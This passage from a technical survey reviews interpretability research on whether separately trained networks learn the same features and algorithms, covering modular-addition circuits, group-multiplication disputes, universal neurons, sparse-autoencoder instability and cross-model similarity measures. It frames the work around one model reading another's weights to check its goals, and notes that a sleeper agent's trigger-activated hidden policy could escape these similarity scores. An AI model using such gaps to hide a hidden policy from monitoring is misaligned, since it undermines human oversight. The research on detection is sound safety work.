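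Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks with matrices. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. According to their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

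where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, tr, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when the three matrices cancel out, which happens when $c$ is the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is the clock formula again. So a frequency on the clock is one choice of representation.

A group has several basic representations, and a network can use any selection of them. For $S_5$, the "sign" representation records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, while the "standard" one uses four-by-four matrices. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on $S_5$ that differed only in their random seed. The networks most often used two representations, usually these two, but some used others or more than two. They also trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each. They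 found the same kind of algorithm in every case, but the representations varied from run to run. They considered this compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the $S_5$ setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion about the algorithm. They noticed that most neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values, which matched cosets. A coset is a set of shuffles that have something in common, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

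In one example, a neuron helps check whether two successive shuffles of five cards move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place $i$, and adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input as $i$ goes from 1 to 5. The second shuffle moves the card in some place $j$ to place 1, and adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as $j$ goes from 1 to 5. The total is zero exactly when $i=j$, which means the card has moved from 5 to 1. If the total is not zero, the network can rule out every answer that moves the card from 5 to 1. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards without matrix multiplication.

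Chughtai and colleagues had found matrix traces in the networks' scores. Stander and colleagues did not dispute this, but argued that a network in effect counts the cosets shared by the correct shuffle and a candidate answer. They proved that this count correlates with the trace under certain conditions. The two groups therefore largely agreed on which patterns were in the weights but disagreed about how the network used them.

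To test their account, Stander and colleagues altered 128 networks in ways that should have predictable effects. Flipping the sign of the contributions from both shuffles should do no harm, because two numbers that cancel still cancel, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Flipping only one should ruin accuracy, which fell to 0%. Replacing the ReLU, which discards negative totals, with an absolute value should give a cleaner check, and the networks' loss did fall, which the matrix account does not predict.

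### An attempt to settle it by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier groups had missed. The matrices in these networks permute a small set of vectors. For shuffles of four cards, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five cards, they can point in five evenly spaced directions in four-dimensional space. Weights built from such vectors show both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, so each group had described individual neurons correctly. But according to Wu and colleagues, neither had precisely described how the neurons combine.

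They then tested whether each explanation could speed up a proof of the network's accuracy. Trying every input establishes a small network's accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee it with less work. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores every wrong one. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right.

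Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Using their own explanation, they proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate. The program that computed the guarantees took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network, and their own explanation gave none for about half. On inspection, many of the networks in that half did not fit their explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same for a whole set of neurons varied between them, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights.

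Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the program has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those tests is therefore little evidence for the coset account.

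The new explanation also makes the choice of representation look less arbitrary. $S_5$ has two four-dimensional representations, and Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks learned one more often than the other. Wu and colleagues point out that a complete circuit for the more common one needs at least 25 neurons, while a circuit for the other needs at least 100. Across all the representations, networks tended to learn a representation more often when the smallest set of vectors it needs was smaller.

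All 100 networks had the same architecture and training data, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of them. This should lower expectations for a reader that shares both with its target.

### One scheme behind clock and pizza

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the differences between clock and pizza are implementation details. They compare the two to programs that search a network of links in the same order but use different ways to store the list of places to visit.

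Their common scheme is modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and these two cosets have only 10 in common. A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so it has no exact cosets of this kind. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on one of the circles.

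The pizza network with frequencies 3, 17 and 44 can illustrate this. Suppose the right answer is 20. These are its closest neighbours on each circle:

| Frequency | Step between neighbours | Numbers closest to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 39, 0, **20**, 40, 1 |
| 17 | 7 | 6, 13, **20**, 27, 34 |
| 44 | 55 (the same as −4) | 28, 24, **20**, 16, 12 |

Only 20 is on every list. The network's actual neurons each respond to a wider stretch of the circle, and more strongly near the middle of that stretch, so the network adds up graded responses instead of intersecting lists.

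McCracken and colleagues studied clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs with one to four layers. When they reordered the inputs by each neuron's step size, the activations of first-layer neurons in all three kinds of network followed the same simple wave. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves, the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. Later layers of the transformers needed extra terms that depend on the sum $a+b$.

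They also proved how many frequencies are enough, on the assumption that a network picks them at random. With $m$ frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with a probability of at least $\rho$ (here a number, not a representation), if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

where $n$ is how many numbers there are. Take $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.95$. For 59 numbers, the right side is 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. For 5,900 numbers, nine are.

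The argument accurately describes what clocks and pizzas have in common, but the distinction between them is still useful. Only pizzas have the weak spot for opposite inputs, and anyone predicting a damaged network's mistakes would need to know about it. McCracken and colleagues also extend their claim to shuffles, relying on Stander and colleagues' coset account, which Wu and colleagues found to be incomplete. McCracken and colleagues have not tested the many groups between modular addition and shuffles, so universality across all groups remains their conjecture.

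A reader that knows the abstract scheme still has to find the details of the particular run. With 59 numbers there are 29 distinct frequencies, since $k$ and $59-k$ give mirror images of the same circle. If a network uses six of them, they could be any of 475,020 combinations. The reader also needs to know which neurons use which frequency and how their waves are shifted.

This remaining work is fairly easy, however. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, shows each neuron's frequency directly. Zhong and colleagues did something similar for a pizza network without attention. When they re-expressed its weight matrices in terms of the circles, almost every hidden unit turned out to serve just one circle. The hard part was knowing to look for circles, and a reader could learn that from a published paper as well as from its own weights.

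A reader that started from the same random weights as the target might have a further advantage. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the starting weights may already contain hints about which features a network will learn. If so, two runs with the same initialization would tend to learn the same frequencies, though none of these studies tested that.

### Several valid explanations of one network

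In the shuffle dispute, there was evidence for two different explanations of the same networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards for a circuit explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate.

In one example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons had learned exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output true if either holds.

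Méloux and colleagues tested explanations in two ways. First, they looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then for logic gates that match what the neurons in each part do. Many different parts computed XOR perfectly, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. Second, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. They overwrote those neurons with their values from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Both of the algorithms they tried passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

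Comparing a reader with a target is harder when more than one explanation can fit the same network. If an automated tool finds one XOR algorithm in the reader and another in the target, the networks may be different, or both explanations may fit both networks and the tool may have stopped at a different one each time. Finding the same algorithm in both is just as ambiguous. A fairer comparison would test every candidate explanation on both networks.

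The difference between clock and pizza can't be explained away like this, because it shows up in the networks' scores when the inputs are nearly opposite. The shuffle dispute fits the pattern better, and a more detailed explanation resolved much of it. Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring that an explanation be unique, only that it predict the network's behaviour or let someone control it. That may be enough for a reader concerned with another model's goals, if the predictions hold in situations the reader hasn't tried.

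### From toy tasks to language models

These experiments show that networks trained on the same data to perfect accuracy can still learn different algorithms, but they don't show how often this happens in language models. Stander and colleagues list the advantages they had over anyone studying a real model, including access to every possible input, a small network and a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly. They still found the work difficult. Chughtai and colleagues did not test larger models, and Zhong and colleagues studied only modular addition.

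There is reason to expect different language models to have more features in common than networks trained on addition do. For addition modulo 59, every frequency works equally well, so chance determines which ones a network learns. Multiplying all the numbers by 17, for instance, leaves the rules of addition unchanged but turns one frequency into another. Features of language differ in usefulness. Knowing that a passage is in French, for example, helps far more in predicting its text than knowing that its fourth word has seven letters. The shuffle networks are an intermediate case, because some of their possible representations take up more of the network's capacity than others, and the runs tended to settle on those that take up less.

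The results on depth suggest the opposite. Circles became much rarer when Zhong and colleagues used several layers instead of one, and language models have dozens. A deeper network can arrange the same computation in more ways, so language models could have similar features but different circuits.

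## Language models that differ only in their random seed

Researchers can train language models with the same architecture and training text but different random seeds, then see which parts of the models match. Depending on the experiment, the seed sets the starting weights, the order of the data, or both. Unlike the addition networks, language models can't be compared on every possible input. Models from different developers differ in many more ways, so comparisons across seeds give a rough upper limit on how much those models are likely to share.

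### Neurons that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five replicas of GPT-2 that started from different random weights. A neuron here is one hidden unit in an MLP layer, and the medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 of them. The researchers ran all five models on the same 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

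Some of these correlations could be high even if individual neurons had no special role. As a baseline, the researchers mixed the neurons in each layer with a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two, averaged over the four other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

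where $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. A neuron whose best match averages 0.8 and whose best mixture averages 0.2 has an excess correlation of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and they acknowledge that no principle dictates this threshold. A neuron with averages of 0.8 and 0.4 would miss it despite having a close counterpart in every model.

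About 1.3% of the neurons passed, or 1,253 in total. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from the research group EleutherAI, and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as the small GPT-2, so size alone can't explain the difference between those two.

The neurons that did recur were often easy to interpret:

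| Kind of neuron | What activates it |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
| Position | How far into the text the token is |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or a verb form |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Canada or medical writing |

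Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal alphabet neuron. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that represents a single thing. The activations of most other neurons roughly followed a bell curve.

Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their output weights, which show how each neuron changes the model's predictions. From about halfway through the medium GPT-2, more and more neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. At the very end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set become more common. All five runs had nearly the same pattern, so a reader could expect to find the same kinds of neuron at the same depth in another run, even if it couldn't match most of them one by one.

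The runs could represent many of the same features even though few of their neurons are universal. One model may use a single neuron for a feature that another spreads over ten, and a search for matching pairs of neurons would miss it. Gurnee and colleagues take the result as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

Later work looked at how such similarities develop during training. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five runs and found that universal neurons appear early and that over 80% of them remain universal from one stage of training to the next. Removing them significantly increased the models' error, so they contribute to the models' predictions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how four runs of one model respond to different patterns in text. The maps were very similar overall, but one region developed differently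 in two of the runs, for reasons the researchers did not investigate.

### Similar scores, different answers

Two runs can perform equally well on a test and still behave differently elsewhere. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same task, all starting from the same pretrained weights. The copies agreed closely on the standard test but diverged widely on sentences that require syntax. A model needs syntax, for example, to tell "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog", because both contain the same words. A model that reads another's weights could therefore be wrong to assume that the other handles unfamiliar cases as it does, even if both started from the same pretrained weights.

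*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 complete training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Changing the seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds.

The individual answers agreed less. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

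$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would by chance. By the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means the two models choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Models this small probably guess often, which would lower agreement even if they had learned much the same things.

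Agreement had been higher early in training, at about 0.7, when the models were only starting to do better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs were choosing the same wrong answers at that stage. If so, two models can agree closely without having learned the same thing.

The researchers also trained probes for seven properties of language, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. The probes worked about equally well across seeds, which suggests that all the runs represent this information. But each run had its own probes, so the result isn't evidence that the runs represent it in the same coordinates.

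In one part of the study, Van der Wal and colleagues calculated summary statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and how much they vary, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Reordering the neurons would not change these statistics, so the researchers did not need to align the runs first. Most runs passed through the states in the same order and, for a given model size, at similar times. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs instead returned to earlier states, and both also had spikes in their training loss and unusually low final accuracy.

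A version of the method fitted only to 31-million-parameter models also identified these two bad runs. A reader might therefore learn something about a larger model's weights from smaller related models it already understands. The result is modest, though, because the two outliers account for most of the variation the method explains, and its predictions were reliable only with data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

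There is less evidence about circuits. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work that found several circuit components appear in Pythia models of every size after 2 to 10 billion tokens of training. These include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. But that work compared models of different sizes rather than different seeds, and *PolyPythias* did not trace circuits in its own runs. Even if a component appeared at the same time in every run, it might work differently from run to run, just as the addition networks used different algorithms to reach the same answers.

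### Runs with the wrong starting weights

When both the starting weights and the data order change, it's unclear which one caused a difference between models. The PolyPythias release therefore includes extra 160-million-parameter models meant to separate the two effects. The three "data-seed" models were supposed to have the same starting weights as the original Pythia-160M but a different data order, and the three "weight-seed" models were supposed to have the same data order but different starting weights.

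Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the weight-seed models trained from the same weights as the original Pythia-160M. At step 0, their weights differed from the original's as much as independent random weights should. The first training step has a learning rate of zero, so it should have left the weights unchanged. But at step 1 they exactly matched the original's, apparently because something had reset them.

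Tang and colleagues checked whether the finished models came from these reset weights by looking at rows of the embedding matrix (the table that turns tokens into vectors) that correspond to no token in the training data. Training only shrinks these rows, so their direction should not change. In all three models, the final rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1.

The weight-seed models are not exact copies of Pythia-160M either. Adam, the training algorithm, keeps a running average of past gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error. This average seems to have retained the first gradient, which came from the discarded weights. That small difference grew until, by the end of training, the weight-seed models were about as far from the original in weight space as the data-seed models were. Sharing starting weights and data order was not enough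 to keep the final weights close together, though distance between weights doesn't measure how much the models' features differ.

Tang and colleagues also found that, contrary to the documentation, the data-seed models don't have the same data orders as the ordinary PolyPythia runs with the same seed numbers. Anyone who paired models from the two sets to hold data order fixed would have varied it too.

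The error does not invalidate the main PolyPythias results, because those come from runs in which both factors were supposed to change. Tang and colleagues confirmed that three of these runs at the 160-million-parameter size start from different weights, but they did not check the other sizes.

The error could affect studies that use the weight-seed models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the extra 160-million-parameter models to study how different kinds of training text contribute over the course of training. It suggested that the pattern may be somewhat more sensitive to data order than to initialization. If it used the faulty runs, whose initializations were supposed to differ, it could not have measured the effect of initialization, and data order would have looked more important even if it wasn't. Gurnee and colleagues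 don't say which Pythia runs they compared, so it is unclear whether the error affects their 1.26% figure.

Tang and colleagues trained two replacement models with properly different starting weights and the original data order. Comparisons that use these models can separate the effects of initialization and data order, but older claims about initialization alone need checking if they rely on the earlier weight-seed models.

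### How much of the disagreement comes from the tool

Neurons are fixed parts of a model, so researchers can list them without training anything, but finding features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires training a separate network with its own random seed. When two SAEs find different features in two models, the difference could come from either the models or the SAEs.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a single model, Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to maximize the average similarity within pairs.

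Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which detects the feature in an activation, and a decoder direction, which adds it back when the SAE rebuilds the activation. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other SAE and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Only 42% of the features met both conditions. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

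Many of the unshared features still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. Among nine SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

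The amount of disagreement depends heavily on the setup:

| Model | SAE | Features that reappear with another SAE seed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, in earlier work that Paulo and Belrose cite | Smaller, with a different activation function | Over 90% |
| GPT-2, in Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 features | About 75% on average |
| Pythia-160M, in Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 features | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, in Paulo and Belrose | About 131,000 features | 30% |

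These figures don't isolate the effect of model size, because the SAEs also differ in size and type, and the matching rules vary. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the number of features in the Pythia SAE, larger SAEs overlapped less. Longer training increased the overlap.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature from one SAE had a close match in the others. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

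The unstable features from different SAEs nevertheless occupied much the same subspace (the set of all directions that a group of features can combine to produce). A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two SAEs each use three features to describe the same three-dimensional space:

| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
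| SAE 2 | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) |

The highest cosine similarity between any feature in the first row and any in the second is 2/3, or about 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs share no features. They use different axes to describe the same model, but weighted sums of either set of features can produce every vector in the space.

Any count of features shared by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on two different models needs a noise floor, meaning the disagreement that remains when both SAEs are trained on the same model. Suppose that SAEs trained on a reader and a target share 25% of their features. If two SAEs trained on the reader alone share only 30%, nearly all of the disagreement between reader and target could come from the SAEs. If those two SAEs share 75% instead, the reader and target probably differ a great deal, at least in the features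 that this kind of SAE can find.

The published figures vary too much to serve as the noise floor for a new comparison. A fair test would train at least two SAEs on each model and compare them within each model, then across the two, using the same SAE size, training data and matching rule throughout. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so researchers usually match their features by checking which ones are active on the same text. The within-model comparisons that set the noise floor have to use this method too.

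Using the same seed for every SAE doesn't solve the problem, and may hide it. Paulo and Belrose discuss an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They later learned that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this. Two SAEs with the same starting weights might have matching features partly because of those weights, rather than because of similarities in the models.

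A reader that finds a plausible automatic explanation for a feature in the target still needs to check whether the feature reappears with another SAE seed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on transformers with random, untrained weights also produced features with plausible explanations.

To reduce the problem, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far more stable features. A reader could do this for its own activations and for the target's before comparing the two, but it would have to train several SAEs for each model.

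## How similar models from different families measure

Models from different developers usually differ in width, depth, training text and tokenizer, so their activations can't be compared number by number. Researchers can instead run both models on the same texts and check whether both arrange them similarly, for example whether texts that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in the other's. This doesn't require training a mapping between their activations.

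### Comparing arrangements instead of coordinates

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares tables of inner products. Run both models on the same $n$ inputs and subtract each model's average activation. Then, for each model, fill an $n \times n$ table with the inner product of every pair of activations. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, the score is

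$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA reaches 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Both tables have $n$ rows and $n$ columns regardless of the models' widths, so CKA can compare a small model with a large one.

CKA ignores rotation, because rotating all the activations together leaves every inner product the same. In the French example at the start, the reader model stored the same facts as the target, but rotated by a quarter turn. Before centring, the inner products between the three pairs of texts are 0, 1 and 1 in both models. CKA is therefore exactly 1, even though the reader's French probe gave the wrong result for two of the three texts.

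CKA also ignores overall scale and gives very little weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary. If activations in both models vary a tenth as much along one direction as along another, the weaker direction counts for a ten-thousandth as much. Two models could therefore have a CKA near 1 even if they represent a feature completely differently, as long as that feature has little effect on the activations.

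Mutual nearest neighbours is a looser measure. For each input, list the $k$ inputs whose activations are closest to it in each model. The score is the fraction of neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all the inputs:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose that two models each place four texts along a line, and take $k=1$:

| Text | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B | Same? |
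|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | 0 | French letter | 0 | French letter | Yes |
| French letter | 1 | French recipe | 3 | English letter | No |
| English recipe | 5 | English letter | 9 | English letter | Yes |
| English letter | 7 | English recipe | 4 | French letter | No |

Two of the four texts keep their nearest neighbour, so the score is 0.5. Choosing neighbours at random would give 1/3 on average, since each text has three possible neighbours. Like CKA, the measure is unaffected by rotation and scale. It also depends only on which text is nearest, not on how far away it is, so moving the English recipe in model B from 9 to 900 would leave the score at 0.5.

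Both scores depend on which inputs the researchers choose. A sleeper agent's hidden policy might not affect either score if none of the inputs contains its trigger. This is a serious limitation for a reader interested in another model's goals, because the behaviour that matters most may be rare.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are like two kinds of shadow, and models trained on either gradually learn to represent the same underlying world.

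The researchers first compared 78 vision models by measuring how much they agreed on the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the models by how many of 19 image classification tasks each could solve. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another.

They then compared vision models with language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. They gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions of those images. For each pair of models, they averaged the language model's activations over all the tokens of a caption, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and kept the highest similarity score. Language models that were better at predicting text were more similar to the vision models by this measure.

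The scores were small in absolute terms. The highest was about 0.16, which means that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours were different. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a large difference that needs explaining. Their early attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data. They preferred nearest neighbours partly because CKA also compares the similarity each model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

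Their theoretical argument imagines a world in which every event has exactly one image and one caption. It concerns contrastive models, which learn to tell observations that occurred close together from observations that did not. At the optimum, the inner product of the activations for $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together. Two events occur together equally often whether a model sees pictures of them or reads about them, so both models end up with the same inner products. In reality, a caption leaves out most of what its image shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that more detailed captions brought the two kinds of model closer. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) have since published a proof for JEPAs, networks that learn by predicting one representation from another, but *Same-State Pairs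 Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes a proof of this kind.

Huh and colleagues did not compare one language model with another in any of their own experiments. Their main data concern models that are much less closely related than two language models are, although their hypothesis is often cited as evidence that language models resemble each other.

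### Fewer shared neighbours among more captions

In a set of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. A vision model and a language model could then both pick it simply because the set has no closer match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) with up to 15 million image-caption pairs. As the set grew, the vision model could find a car in the same pose, while the language model could find a caption about the same make of car.

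For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama 3B, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. The measure doesn't force such a drop, since the 3-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLlama continued to agree on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time as the set grew to a million captions.

The score between vision and language models did remain stable when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood along with the set, keeping it at 1% of the items. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Huh and colleagues had reported that better language models agree more with vision models. That trend also held with the 1% neighbourhood, but it disappeared with ten neighbours among a million captions.

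*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) discusses a result that helps explain why the size of the neighbourhood matters. Assuming no ties, two models always agree on which of two texts is closer to a third if and only if each text has the same $k$ nearest neighbours in both models, for every $k$. A score for one value of $k$ tests agreement at only one level of detail.

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models, using the original 1,024 images. It partly continued when they ranked the models by how well they predict text or complete everyday descriptions, but not when they ranked them by reasoning and knowledge tests. In that case, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average similarity did.

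### How much similarity appears by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) had raised a different problem in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Large models can score higher than small ones even when their activations have nothing in common. If two models produce independent random activations of width $d$ for $n$ inputs, their expected CKA is above zero and grows roughly with $d/n$. In the original comparison, this ratio went up to 8. Depth also biases the score, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. There are 144 possible pairs between two 12-layer models and 1,600 between two 40-layer models, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

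To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the entire search over layers 200 times. They then found the score $\tau$ that random pairings exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.29 if $\tau$ is 0.3, and zero if $\tau$ is 0.5 or higher.

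Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the whole arrangement.

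Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the set, so this agreement is coarse as well. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object instead that the nearest-neighbour measure differs from CKA in two ways. It is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole set and uses numerical similarities. When the two measures disagree, either difference could be responsible.

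You et al. separated them with a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. For each model, they connected all the inputs into a single network with the smallest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, then counted the links the two trees shared. In the four-text example, model A's tree joins the French recipe to the French letter, the French letter to the English recipe, and the English recipe to the English letter. Model B's tree has the same first and last links, but its middle link joins the French letter to the English letter. The models share two of three links, so they score 0.67.

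This measure also rose with model ability after the same correction for chance. Agreement weakened when You and colleagues also required the shared links to have similar lengths. At the strictest setting they illustrate, a link that is even 1% longer in one model gets almost no weight, and the rising trend largely flattens. So more able vision and language models agree more on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole set, but their agreement on how far apart those items are is much weaker.

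Finding the right rotation would not be enough to translate accurately between a vision model and a language model. If the two differed only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, their relative distances would match exactly, but the measured distances do not.

### Matching features across language models

Two language models may arrange texts similarly without using the same features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features directly, using SAEs trained separately on each model. Their four main comparisons paired Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, and an instruction-trained Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair comes from one developer because the method only works if both models split text into the same tokens.

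The researchers ran both models on the same text, between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens depending on the models. For each feature in one SAE, they found the feature in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. They discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and kept only pairs that shared at least one word among their five most activating tokens. They also removed cases where several features matched the same one. These filters usually left about 20% of the pairs, but 7% in the Llama comparison.

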